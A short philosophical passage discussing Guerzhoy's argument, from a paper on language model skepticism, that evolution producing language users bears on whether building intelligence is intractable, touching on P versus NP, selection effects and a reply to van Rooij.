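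One might argue that producing human intelligence can't have been too hard, because physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that someone who accepts that these processes were physical, but thinks the task is intractable unless P equals NP, must believe either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option involves a selection effect, because only planets where it happened have anyone on them to ask the question. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an accident.

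Another possibility, which follows from Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij, is that producing intelligent creatures is intractable in general but was easy in the case that arose on Earth. Evolution did not have to produce language and could succeed with any kind of mind within reach. If so, human intelligence is good evidence that at least one route to intelligence was manageable, but weak evidence about how hard problems are for an agent that must reach a goal set by someone else.
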